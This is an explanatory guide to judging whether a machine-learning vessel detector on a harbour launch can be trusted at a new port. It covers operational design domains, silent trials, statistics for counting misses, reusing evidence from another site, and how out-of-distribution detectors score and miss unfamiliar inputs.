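The ODD also ruled out fog, but the data had no record of weather or lighting, so the monitor checked only the cone. When the researchers added artificial fog to test pictures, the position readings stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect the fog. A monitor on the launch would have the same gap. It could check the harbour limits with a satellite receiver and daylight with a clock, but without a visibility sensor it would show "inside ODD" in thick haze. Before relying on such an indicator, the skipper should ask which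 of the stated conditions it checks.

The ISO standard also calls for the system to forecast that it is about to leave its ODD, early enough to hand over control, bring the vehicle to a safe state or switch to a reduced mode. But the standard doesn't cover the requirements for monitoring each attribute, so how much warning the system gives is another question for the developer.

### When a site passes the check and shouldn't

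Some limits are too vague to apply. "Daylight" might end at sunset or when the street lamps come on. A better limit would be "no more than 20 minutes after sunset", or a value in lux, which the developer can supply by looking up the darkest recording in the tests. "Traffic of craft under 12 metres" is also vague. If a 30-metre ferry crosses Port B at noon, the limit could mean that the launch is outside its ODD until the ferry has gone, or only that the claim doesn't cover the ferry itself. The ferry could also hide a dinghy, so until the developer clarifies the limit, the cautious reading is that the launch is outside its ODD whenever the ferry is near.

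Each condition can also be within its limits even though the combination was never tested. Suppose the skipper sorts cases by three levels of visibility, three of light, three of sea state, five types of craft and four kinds of background. That makes 540 combinations. A test on 2,000 vessels would average fewer than four per combination, and most would fall into a few common combinations. If Port A was always calm when it was hazy, no recording shows a dinghy in haze and chop, even though haze and chop are each within their limits.

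A good ODD states the limits that depend on each other. In ISO's example, a vehicle may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance extracted rules of this kind from simulations of the parking car. In one set of lighting, fog and sun conditions, their rules put the car inside its ODD up to about 44 km/h and outside it above that speed. Another rule contradicts this by putting the car back inside above about 57 km/h, provided the rain stays below a limit. The rules are in a form that lets a reader catch the contradiction.

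Finally, a correct record goes out of date. A bank of haze moving at 10 knots covers 2,000 metres in about six and a half minutes, so a reading taken before casting off may be wrong before the launch leaves the harbour. Other changes take months, such as a fishing season opening or a marina extending its pontoons across the background. It helps to note next to each entry how long it is likely to hold.

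### The objection that the model has a domain of its own

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, think that this approach relies too heavily on human categories. People write ODDs around conditions they understand and find difficult, such as fog and rain, but a model processes arrays of numbers and may fail under different ones. They give the example of a widely used object detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also warn against assuming that fog or rain will be as hard for the model as for a person. They think that tightening the ODD and adding more data will at best prevent a few more failures, and may create false confidence.

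The cited road accident happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when a test car with an automated driving system killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The system repeatedly changed its classification of her, lost the information about her path, and failed to warn the distracted safety driver. An attribute-by-attribute check would probably not have helped, because a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, and an operational design domain (ODD) for city streets would normally include pedestrians and cyclists. But the company running the tests could have known that people cross roads pushing bicycles, and tested that case beforehand. It could also have asked what would happen if the safety driver looked away.

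Ryan and McDermid are right that a column of "inside" entries doesn't show that the model works, but their alternative is less persuasive. They propose to test the model until its real domain becomes clear, and then design safeguards around the gaps. They admit that they don't know how feasible this is, and retraining could move the gaps. A skipper certainly can't do this testing. Whether fog is harmless depends on the model. In the simulated haze that Feng and colleagues used, the detector's accuracy fell as visibility fell, so human intuition was at least right that haze makes detection harder.

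A human-readable ODD is still useful because the people at the site can act on it. The skipper can check it before switching anything on, and the harbour master or an insurer can hold the owner to it. If conditions at the site fall outside the ODD, the safety case gives no support, which is a good reason to hold back. Meeting the ODD removes only one reason for doubt, since even in Port A the system misses grey inflatables in front of the wall.

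The kind of mistake the safety case covers also matters. A boat painted on Port B's quay wall might set off a false warning on every trip, but the 1% claim would still be true because it covers only missed vessels.

*When and How Severely* (2026) goes some way towards what Ryan and McDermid want by basing limits on a driving model's measured behaviour. For each scenario, it records the level of disturbance at which the model's error first exceeds a 15% budget, and how often the resulting changes are severe. Stopping at signals and passing another vehicle had the same threshold, but the failures at stop signals were severe and those in passing were mild. An operator who saw only the thresholds would treat the two alike. The launch would benefit from separate visibility limits for motorboats and canoes, and a note that a canoe can't get out of the way as quickly.

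### Operating conditions derived from data

Developers can also work backwards and derive the ODD from recordings. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded set of conditions as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. A new set of conditions x gets an affinity αᵢ(x) to each recorded point, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The overall affinity is

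α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If a morning in Port B has an affinity of 0.6 to one recording from Port A, 0.5 to another, and almost none to the rest, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The morning counts as inside if the total reaches a threshold. The developer sets this threshold using held-back recordings, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar conditions. If the developer knows of conditions that must stay outside, the method reduces the influence of nearby recordings until those conditions score low enough.

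This deals with some of the untested combinations. Christensen and colleagues tried the method on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system after removing one region of it. The convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that encloses all the data, wrongly accepted 55% of held-out points from that region. An ODD written as a separate range for each attribute can do no better, because those ranges form a box that contains the hull. The new method wrongly accepted about 4%, and about 0.5% once the researchers told it which points to exclude.

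The method is cautious enough to reject many permitted conditions. In the main tests, more than 99% of the conditions it accepted were inside the known ODD. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of conditions like the recorded ones, it accepted only 59% of the test conditions inside the ODD for the vertical part of the system, and 46% for the horizontal part. The recordings did not cover large parts of the permitted range.

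Even so, this isn't the model's own domain in Ryan and McDermid's sense. Christensen and colleagues write that the method shows where the data is dense, not where operation is safe, so an unsafe condition that someone recorded stays inside the domain. They haven't tested how the method handles a shift between development and use. The method also covers only the attributes that somebody chose to record. If those were visibility, sun height and wave height, a bright, calm morning would score very well even with many canoes on the water, because the number of canoes wouldn't affect the score.

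### The check at Port B

The skipper spends a week in Port B and checks the visibility at 07:00, 09:00, 12:00, 15:00 and 18:00 each day. As before, if the skipper can see the chimney 2,300 metres from the berth, visibility is inside the 2,000-metre limit. If a breakwater light 1,900 metres away is hidden, visibility is outside the limit. If only the light is visible, visibility could be inside or outside the limit, so the skipper records "unknown".

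Of the 35 readings, 26 are inside, five are outside and four are unknown. All nine doubtful ones come from the 07:00 and 09:00 readings. The rest of the check looks like this:

| Condition | Stated limit | Found at Port B | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A harbour | A harbour, but the route runs 600 metres beyond the breakwater | Inside up to the breakwater, outside beyond it |
| Light | Daylight | The last trip ends at dusk | Inside, except unknown for the last trip |
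| Visibility | At least 2,000 metres | Haze on most mornings | Inside at noon and later; mixed at 07:00 and 09:00 |
| Length of craft | Under 12 metres | A 30-metre ferry twice a day | Outside while the ferry is near |
| Wooden canoes | None stated | About 40 a day, at all hours | Unknown |
| Fishing rafts | None stated | Three, moored near the entrance | Unknown |
| Moored boats in the background | None stated | About 40, against 15 in the developer's photographs | Unknown |

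The bottom three rows come from the pass that started at the quay. Without them, the skipper would have a tidy record that listed a few restrictions but omitted the boats that most need an entry.

The clear afternoons are weaker evidence than they seem. If one in eight readings from noon onwards were hazy over the year, 21 independent readings would all be clear about 6% of the time. The actual chance would be higher because haze tends to last all day. The skipper should keep looking for the chimney on every trip.

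The owner can deal with most of the "outside" entries by changing the plan. The launch can start at noon and turn back at the breakwater, and the skipper can post a lookout when the ferry is due. The noon start might be unnecessary if readings at 10:00 and 11:00 turn out clear, but finding out would take another week. Rescheduling won't avoid the canoes, because they are out all day. More readings from the quay won't help either, so the canoe entry stays "unknown" until somebody runs the system with canoes in front of the camera.

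## Trying the system on local cases before relying on it

The skipper's check of Port B left the canoes marked "unknown", and running the system with canoes in front of the camera can settle that entry. The safe way to do this is a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which the system processes local cases, nobody acts on its output, and someone compares the output with what was there. The launch keeps its lookout throughout, so the people in the canoes are at no more risk than with the system off.

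### A silent trial at a children's hospital

Hospitals have published detailed accounts of such trials. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto, of a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones have a blockage that will need surgery. On held-back images from the original data, the model scored 0.90 on a common measure, the chance that it ranks a blocked kidney above an unblocked one. Guessing would score 0.50.

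From August to December 2020, the team ran the model on 523 kidneys from new patients. The doctors treated the infants as usual and never saw the predictions. A separate research team recorded the predictions and later collected the decisions about surgery. With those decisions taken as the correct answers, the model's score fell to 0.50.

The team first suspected that differences in the patients were the cause, since the new patients were younger than those in the training data and had a different proportion of left and right kidneys. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. Most of the problem came from the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new ones to JPEG before the model read them raised the score to 0.85. A ward manager comparing patients with the stated operating conditions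 would be unlikely to think of checking the file format.

Because the researchers had used the first trial to find the fix, they needed fresh cases to test it. They retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second trial on 711 kidneys, in which it scored 0.91.

The failed trial also shows why counting misses isn't enough. At the team's chosen alarm threshold, the model flagged every kidney, healthy or blocked, so it would have passed a test that counted only misses.

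### Choosing cases and recording the right answers

A realistic test should include each kind of case in proportion to how often it occurs in use, according to *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017). The skipper can approximate this by choosing trips in advance and counting every vessel that comes within 500 metres. Reviewing only the warnings would leave out the boats the system missed, because they produce no warning. Each approach by a boat counts as one case, however many pictures the camera takes.

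A second person on deck, who can't see the system's screen, provides the correct answers by writing down the time, type of craft and visibility for each vessel. Hiding the screen keeps the system's errors from influencing this record, as well as from endangering the boats. If the surgeons in Toronto had seen the model's predictions, they might have operated on some infants because of them, which would have made the model appear right.

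Observers miss things too, especially in haze. If the observer and the system both overlook a canoe, it is never counted and the measured miss rate is too low. Reviewing a video recording afterwards will catch some of these misses.

The skipper also has to decide what counts as an error, since the 1% claim doesn't specify whether a warning at 60 metres is one. A reasonable rule for Port B might be to count any warning given at less than 300 metres as a miss. False warnings need a separate limit, such as two an hour, because otherwise a system that beeps constantly would pass.

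Some entries in the log will be unclear. When it is uncertain which kinds of failure occurred, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates the confidence under each possible classification and uses the lowest. On the launch, that means counting a doubtful entry as a miss.

It helps to add some difficult cases on purpose. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* expects hospitals to try a system during this stage on awkward inputs such as scans that metal implants have badly distorted. The skipper could ask a fisherman to paddle past the harbour wall with the sun low behind him. These cases belong on a separate page of the log because adding them on purpose changes how often they occur.

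### How many cases are enough

If the system's true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through n cases without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is 5% or less and the system misses none, the skipper can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p. For a 1% limit, this takes 299 cases without a miss, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05.

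One miss doesn't have to end the trial, but it makes the trial longer. The chance of no more than one miss is (1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which drops below 0.05 at n = 473 for the same limit. The same method gives these numbers of cases at 95% confidence:

| Miss rate to rule out | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

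This is a hard test for a system that only just meets its claim. With a true miss rate of 0.95%, the launch's system would get through 299 cases without a miss about 6% of the time. Even at 0.5%, half the rate the claim allows, it would pass only 22% of the time. A failed trial therefore leaves the claim unsupported at Port B but doesn't show that it is false. An owner who wants a better chance of passing has to plan for more cases and allow some misses.

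The skipper has to make that plan before the first trip. Otherwise, a skipper might set out to record 299 cases, see one miss, and then decide to carry on to 473. If the true miss rate is exactly 1%, the system passes a single test of either length about 5% of the time, but it passes about 7.6% of the time if the skipper allows both. Dropping a miss because "the sun was in the lens" would distort the result more. The skipper can guard against both problems by writing down the number of cases, what counts as a miss and how many misses are allowed, and leaving a copy with the harbour master.

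If the developer responds to a miss with a software fix, the skipper should either restart the count from zero or continue the existing one, whichever requires more cases. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. With the numbers above, this depends on when the miss happened. After a miss at case 50, a fresh start needs 299 more cases and the continued count needs 423. After a miss at case 250, a fresh start still needs 299, but the continued count needs only 223.

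This arithmetic assumes independent cases, but the 40 or so canoes that leave Port B each day are probably much the same ones every day. If the system can't detect a certain low, grey canoe, it will miss it every morning, and a week of records will contain far fewer than 280 independent cases. Testers often justify the assumption by pointing out that cases are rare and that the system resets in between. For those who doubt it, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a method that allows for related outcomes. Without such a method, the skipper can at least spread the trial over more days and more boats, and treat 299 as a minimum.

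### Twelve canoes among 299 vessels

Suppose the system misses none of the 299 vessels in the trial, but only 12 of them are canoes because most canoes kept more than 500 metres from the launch's route. The upper limit on the miss rate for canoes alone is the value of p at which (1 − p)¹² equals 0.05, or about 22%, so the trial is consistent with a system that misses more than one canoe in five.

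Both results can be true. Canoes made up 4% of the cases, so missing 22% of them adds only 0.9 percentage points to the overall miss rate, which could still be below 1%. The claim would then hold for the harbour's traffic as a whole but not for the fishermen's canoes.

The Toronto model has the same gap. Kwong and colleagues count its high figures across subgroups as support for its safety, but the second trial's figure for girls rests on only six blocked kidneys. The model caught all six, which still leaves an upper limit of about 39% on its miss rate.

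The remedy is to test the system on more canoes than the boat would meet by chance. With 59 canoes and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate for canoes falls to 5%. The skipper can reach that number sooner by steering slowly towards canoes, as long as the log marks those encounters so that the overall miss rate can be calculated with each type of craft weighted by its normal share.

### Weighting the results by situation

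More haze can make the 1% claim false in the same way as the extra rowing boats in the first section. Suppose the system misses 0.5% of vessels in clear air and 5% in light haze, with visibility still above the 2,000-metre limit. If 10% of vessels pass in haze in Port A and 40% in Port B, the overall miss rate is 0.95% in Port A and 2.3% in Port B. The claim fails once more than about 11% of vessels pass in haze, so Port A only narrowly meets it.

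Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, give a method for this. They divide the ODD into situations, such as "rain, at night", and count successes and failures separately for each. With r successes and s failures, the estimated success rate is (r + 1) / (r + s + 2). Each situation also has an uncertainty score, 2 / (r + s + 2), which shrinks as cases accumulate. The overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs. If the observer can't tell which situation applied, they split the case between situations, for example 0.8 to haze and 0.2 to clear air.

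Herd and colleagues first ran a simulation in which they knew the true failure rates, and after 5,000 cycles the estimates were close to those rates. They then tested an object detector on a large set of driving images. It found 65% of the people both overall and in clear daylight, 58% on rainy nights, and only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

They treat the result in fog mainly as a sign of too little data, which would justify either restricting use or testing more. That seems too generous to the detector. Detecting only five of 22 people would be very unlikely if the true detection rate were 65%, unless most of those people appeared in the same few pictures. The evidence is enough to justify not using the system in fog while somebody collects more.

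In this experiment, the weighted estimate for people matched the simple overall figure because both used the mix in the test pictures, but the uncertainty was about 21 times higher. The estimate changes when an operator enters the mix at a different site. For the trial at Port B, the formula gives a miss rate of 1/14, or about 7%, for the 12 canoes, and 1/289, or about 0.35%, for the other 287 vessels. With canoes at 4% of the traffic, the overall estimate is 0.6%. If the fishing season brings them up to 20%, it is 1.7%. The 7% mostly reflects the formula's starting assumption of an even chance of a miss, which is pessimistic for a system that seldom misses, but it fairly reflects how little 12 canoes can establish.

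The method depends on recording the situation correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately counted clear-day results as foggy-dawn results, the estimate for foggy dawns improved, and a few such errors were enough because there was so little real data. They also treat every miss as equally serious, although missing a person close by is worse than missing one far away. The number of situations multiplies quickly, as with the 540 combinations in the previous section, so a skipper is better off with four or five that seem likely to matter than with a complete grid of mostly empty cells. The estimate leaves out any situation that nobody thought to list.

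### How far the record from Port A counts

Reusing the old record would save a lot of trips. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how much of it survives when the mix of cases changes, for tests in which nothing failed. For each class of case, divide its share of the new traffic by the number of old tests in that class. The largest result, multiplied by about 3, is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20.)

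Suppose the developer had recorded 1,200 vessels in Port A without a miss, 120 of them in haze. The limit is 0.1 × 3/120, or 0.25%, for Port A and 0.4 × 3/120, or 1%, for Port B. Because haze is four times as common at Port B, the 1,200 old tests count for only as much as 300 tests there. Those 300 are made up of all 120 hazy cases and 180 of the clear ones, which together match Port B's 40:60 mix of hazy to clear.

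Port A had no canoes, so its data can't be used to estimate how often the system misses them. In the worst case, it misses all of them. If canoes are 4% of the traffic in Port B, no amount of evidence from Port A can bring the upper limit on the overall miss rate below 4%.

Even if the old tests included a rare class, the limit can rise when that class becomes more common in use. In one of Bishop and Povyakalo's examples, 3,000 tests without a failure support a limit of 0.1%, but only six of the tests belong to the rarest class. If that class makes up 10.2% of cases in use instead of 0.2%, the limit rises to 4%. Adding 300 tests of that class beforehand would have kept the limit to about 0.2%. A developer who expects to sell to other harbours could therefore give rare boats a much larger share of the tests than they have of local traffic.

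This calculation assumes that haze in Port B is no harder for the system than haze in Port A. It also suits systems that rarely fail, such as the Sizewell B nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, which testers put through 5,000 simulated demands. A detector that misses 0.95% of vessels would almost never get through 1,200 cases without a miss. For the launch, it makes more sense to reweight the developer's miss rate for each situation.

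Another approach includes the assessor's judgment that the new place is no worse than the old one. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor must state, before seeing the evidence, how likely they think each possible failure rate is. These beliefs together are called a prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few such beliefs and then uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

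Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply it to a self-driving car that has run through the winter in a city and will now run there in summer. Their assessor starts out 80% sure that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises that to 89.9%, the same increase that about 120 more summer scenarios without a failure would give. More winter driving would add little, because the assessor's starting beliefs limit how much winter evidence can raise the confidence.

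An exchange rate of about eight to one is modest, and Port B doesn't qualify for even that. The 90% in the example relies on difficult scenarios falling from 14% in winter to 9% in summer, but moving from Port A to Port B brings more haze and a new kind of boat. An owner moving a launch from Port B to Port A would have a better argument.

Owners also tend to infer future safety from a clean record. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) shows that this can be sound. Someone who was initially 90% sure that a system had no dangerous faults can, after a period without mishaps, be about 94% confident that a further period five times as long will also be free of them. By that reasoning, a year without mishaps in Port A would justify the same confidence in the next five.

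But the calculation assumes that neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes, so it doesn't apply after a move to Port B unless someone can show that the change isn't for the worse. Bishop and colleagues also doubt that anyone could be so sure of a complex control system built on machine learning, though they think such confidence is plausible for a simple safety monitor. A single mishap removes the confidence entirely. The launch also had a lookout on deck all year, who may deserve much of the credit for its safety record.

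### Estimating accuracy without right answers

Recording the right answers takes the most work in a trial, so developers look for ways to do without them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, notes that right answers are often unavailable once a system is in use. Teams then track changes in the inputs, or in the mix of the model's outputs, instead of measuring accuracy directly.

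Other methods estimate the model's accuracy. The simplest is to average its confidence scores. If a model is 90% confident about each of 1,000 pictures, and its confidence matches how often it is right, about 900 of its answers are correct. But its confidence may no longer match its accuracy in a new harbour. The method also works poorly for detectors, because a detector gives confidence scores for the boats it finds, and a canoe it misses altogether may have no score to average.

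A developer can also train a second model and count how often the two disagree. This works if they make different mistakes, but two models trained on data from Port A may both miss the same canoes and so agree. Reweighting is a third method of this kind when the miss rates come from Port A and the skipper only counts how many vessels pass in haze at Port B. It gives the right figure if only the share of vessels in haze differs between the ports.

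No method that uses only the pictures, the model's outputs and the old data from Port A can estimate the miss rate correctly under every kind of shift. The fishing rafts at Port B, for example, look like the mooring floats that the system learned to ignore. Suppose the harbour rules start counting rafts as vessels on Monday, while the pictures and the outputs stay the same as on Sunday. Any such method must then give the same estimate on both days. But if rafts are three in every 100 vessels under the new rule, the miss rate rises by about three percentage points, so the estimate is wrong on at least one of the two days.

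The same problem can arise without a rule change. Each method works only if something has stayed the same, either the match between confidence and accuracy or the miss rate in haze. To check that it has, somebody has to collect some correct answers at the new site. An estimate made without them is still useful as an early warning. If the estimate is bad, the skipper can call the developer without running a full trial, but the trial is still necessary if the estimate is good.

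### How often hospitals test on their own patients

The best-known warning from medicine is the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals had already adopted it widely when outside evaluators tested it on other patients. Kwong and colleagues report that it was poor at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't, and that its predicted risks didn't match what happened.

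Many American hospitals test their predictive models locally, but many do not. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, a study based on 2023 data found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. These evaluations used the hospital's own data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Better-funded hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that had bought theirs. Yet hospitals that buy models have more need to test them, since a model from outside is more likely to have been trained on data from different patients.

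The US government's health technology office (ASTP, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their patient records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023, based on an American Hospital Association survey. Most had evaluated models for accuracy and bias, but fewer had evaluated all or most of their models. A hospital that checked only one model out of ten can still be counted as having evaluated models, so the higher figures probably overstate how much evaluation hospitals do.

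A more recent, second-hand figure is less encouraging. MedIndexer's *Hospitals Are All In on AI* (2026), a summary of a news story, reports that over 90% of US health systems use AI tools from outside suppliers, but fewer than half can test such tools before clinical use.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals introduce and oversee these systems, finds that methods for silent trials vary, with no standard to follow. It cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance on these trials and little agreement even on what to call them. For now, a ward manager has to decide the same things as the skipper, starting with which cases count and who will record the right answers.

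## How out-of-distribution detectors work

A silent trial measures how well the system handled the boats it met, but it gives no warning when the next unusual one appears. Some suppliers therefore add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, software that scores how much an input differs from the training data. The detector doesn't need to be given the correct answers while it runs, so it can check every camera image.

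The skipper sees only a warning light. The detector turns the picture into a single number, the score, and switches the light on if the score crosses a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set the threshold using familiar pictures alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a typical method. The developer chooses the share α of familiar pictures that may trigger a warning, scores n reference pictures, sorts the scores from low to high, and uses the score at position n × (1 − α) as the threshold. With 1,000 pictures from Port A and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 950th score.

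The developer therefore decides how often the detector warns about familiar pictures. How often it catches unfamiliar ones depends on how far the two groups' scores overlap. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, report that with one common set of familiar pictures and thresholds set this way, detectors accepted between 32% and 91% of unfamiliar inputs.

The term "false positive rate" can mislead a buyer because, in these papers, a positive result means that the input is familiar. A false positive is therefore a missed warning, in which the detector accepts an unfamiliar input. An "FPR95 of 30%" means a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs also accepts 30% of unfamiliar ones.

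### The model's own confidence

A model that sorts pictures into K classes first produces a raw score fᵢ for each class. It then converts these into confidences that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_K)).

The simplest detector warns when the model's highest confidence in any class is low. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a model that reads handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Real digits still scored higher than noise about 90% of the time, so the confidence was useful for ranking pictures even though it was not a reliable probability.

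Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the same raw scores differently. Their detector warns when the "energy" is high:

E = −log(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_K)).

Confidence depends only on the differences between the raw scores, while energy also depends on their size. Suppose the launch's system gives a motorboat 10 for "vessel" and 2 for "no vessel", and gives a canoe 5 and −3. The difference is 8 both times, so the confidence is 99.97% for both boats. The energies are about −10 and −5, so a threshold of −7 would flag the canoe. Liu and colleagues tested both methods on six sets of unfamiliar pictures, with each threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. The confidence score accepted 51% of the unfamiliar pictures, and the energy score accepted 33%.

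### Distance from the training data

Before a neural network gives its answer, it turns a picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called features. Pictures that the network processes in similar ways have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new picture's features are from those of the training pictures.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average, relative to the usual spread in that direction. If f(x) is the list of features, μ the average for a class and Σ the covariance matrix, a table of how the features vary and move together, the squared distance is

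D² = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ).

When there are several classes, the detector uses the nearest one.

With only two features, this is easy to work out by hand. Suppose the launch's system computes two features for each object it picks out, and that the first happens to rise with the object's length and the second with its height above the water. For vessels in Port A, the averages are 10 and 6. Each feature has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3 because longer boats there tend to stand higher. If a and b are a vessel's differences from the two averages, the formula becomes

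D² = (4a² − 6ab + 4b²) / 7.

A large motorboat has features of 13 and 9, so a and b are both 3, and D² is (36 − 54 + 36) / 7, or about 2.6. A canoe is long but low, with features of 13 and 3, so a is 3, b is −3, and D² is (36 + 54 + 36) / 7, or 18. If the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, 5% of familiar vessels score above 5.99. With that threshold, the detector accepts the motorboat and warns about the canoe. Few boats at Port A are both long and low, although neither the canoe's length nor its height is unusual there by itself.

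Real features may not follow a bell-shaped distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested for one and didn't find it, so they use a method that doesn't assume it. They scale each list of features to length 1, then measure the distance from the new list z to the k-th nearest training picture's list, r = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖. In one experiment k was 50, so a single odd training picture couldn't make an unfamiliar input look familiar.

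Sun and colleagues compared several scores on one model, trained on photographs of ten kinds of object. Here are the shares of unfamiliar pictures that four of them accepted, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures:

| Score | House numbers | Textures | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top confidence | 60% | 66% | 62% |
| Energy | 54% | 55% | 43% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9% | 23% | 84% |
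| Nearest-neighbour distance | 28% | 27% | 48% |

The Mahalanobis score was the best of the four on house numbers and the worst on places. Nobody can tell in advance which of these test sets canoes would resemble, so a supplier's average over several sets is weak evidence of how well a detector would work at Port B.

### Reconstruction, image properties and boxes

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then rebuilds the picture from it. If a developer trains one on Port A, it should rebuild Port A's scenes well and unfamiliar scenes badly. A common score is the mean squared error, (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where xᵢ is the value of pixel i, x̂ᵢ is its rebuilt value and n is the number of pixels. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a reconstruction-based detector, which did better than top confidence on some tasks but not all.

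Averaging the error over the whole picture makes a small unfamiliar object hard to detect. Suppose a picture has a million pixels, the usual error is 0.001 per pixel, and a canoe covers 500 pixels. Even if the error on the canoe is 0.1 per pixel, a hundred times the usual level, the average rises only to about 0.00105.

Other detectors measure simple properties of the picture. Dario and colleagues used four for their runway system, including brightness and quantity of edges. For each property, they fitted a curve to the values from the training pictures and marked off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects a picture if any of its four values is extreme. If each check wrongly flags 2% of familiar pictures, the four together can flag up to 8%. This kind of monitor is better at detecting haze, which blurs edges across the whole picture, than a canoe, which hardly changes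 any of the four values.

A box monitor applies a similar range check inside the model. In *Outside the Box* (2019), Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling record the range of values that each neuron, or computing unit, takes during training. The monitor warns if a new input gives any neuron it watches a value outside that neuron's range.

Suppose the two features in the worked example ranged from 4 to 16 and from 0 to 12 in Port A. The canoe's values of 13 and 3 are inside both ranges, so a single box accepts the canoe that the Mahalanobis detector flagged. Developers can reduce this problem by sorting the training values into groups and drawing a smaller box around each. Guérin and colleagues also recommend leaving out training pictures that the model got wrong. Across 54 tests, leaving them out meant that a box monitor caught an average of 77% of the model's errors, up from 75%, while the share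 of its warnings that were correct barely changed.

### Monitoring the input or the model's behaviour

Dario and colleagues classify monitors by the data they use. An input monitor uses only the image or other sensor data, so a warning means that the input is unusual. A behaviour monitor uses the model's internal values or its output. Its warning could mean that the input is unusual or that the model has processed an ordinary input incorrectly, and the monitor cannot distinguish these cases. Methods that use image properties or a separate autoencoder are input monitors. Methods that use confidence, energy, boxes or either kind of feature distance are behaviour monitors, although most papers call them OOD detectors.

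Guérin and colleagues classify ways of testing a detector rather than the detectors themselves. A developer can test the same detector by measuring how many unfamiliar inputs it catches or how many of the model's errors it catches. The second test is closer to what a skipper needs, because the model can detect some unfamiliar boats and miss familiar ones, such as the grey inflatables.

To measure how much this matters, they simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true labels "familiar" and "unfamiliar". They tested it with three sets of familiar pictures, nine unfamiliar sets for each, and two model designs. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new kinds of object, the model got all of them wrong and the detector caught all of those errors. In most of these tests, the detector still missed more than 7% of the model's total errors, because those errors were on familiar pictures. It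 missed a larger share when the unfamiliar pictures were brightened, blurred or altered by an attacker.

The box monitor that Dario and colleagues built scores only objects that the model has detected, using the model's internal values for each one. If the launch's system misses a canoe completely, such a monitor has nothing to score. The safety case's 1% claim is about missed vessels, so the skipper needs a monitor that also examines the rest of the picture.

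### One picture or a whole harbour

A warning about one picture helps the skipper decide whether to trust the system at that moment. The owner wants to know whether Port B as a whole is unfamiliar, and a test on a batch of pictures suits that question better.

The simplest batch test counts warnings. Suppose the detector flags 5% of vessels in Port A and 48 of the first 400 in Port B. At Port A's rate, it would flag about 20 of those 400, give or take 4. Chance alone would very rarely produce 48. Any one of the 48 warnings could be false, but together they are strong evidence that the ports differ. As in the silent trial, each approach by a boat counts once.

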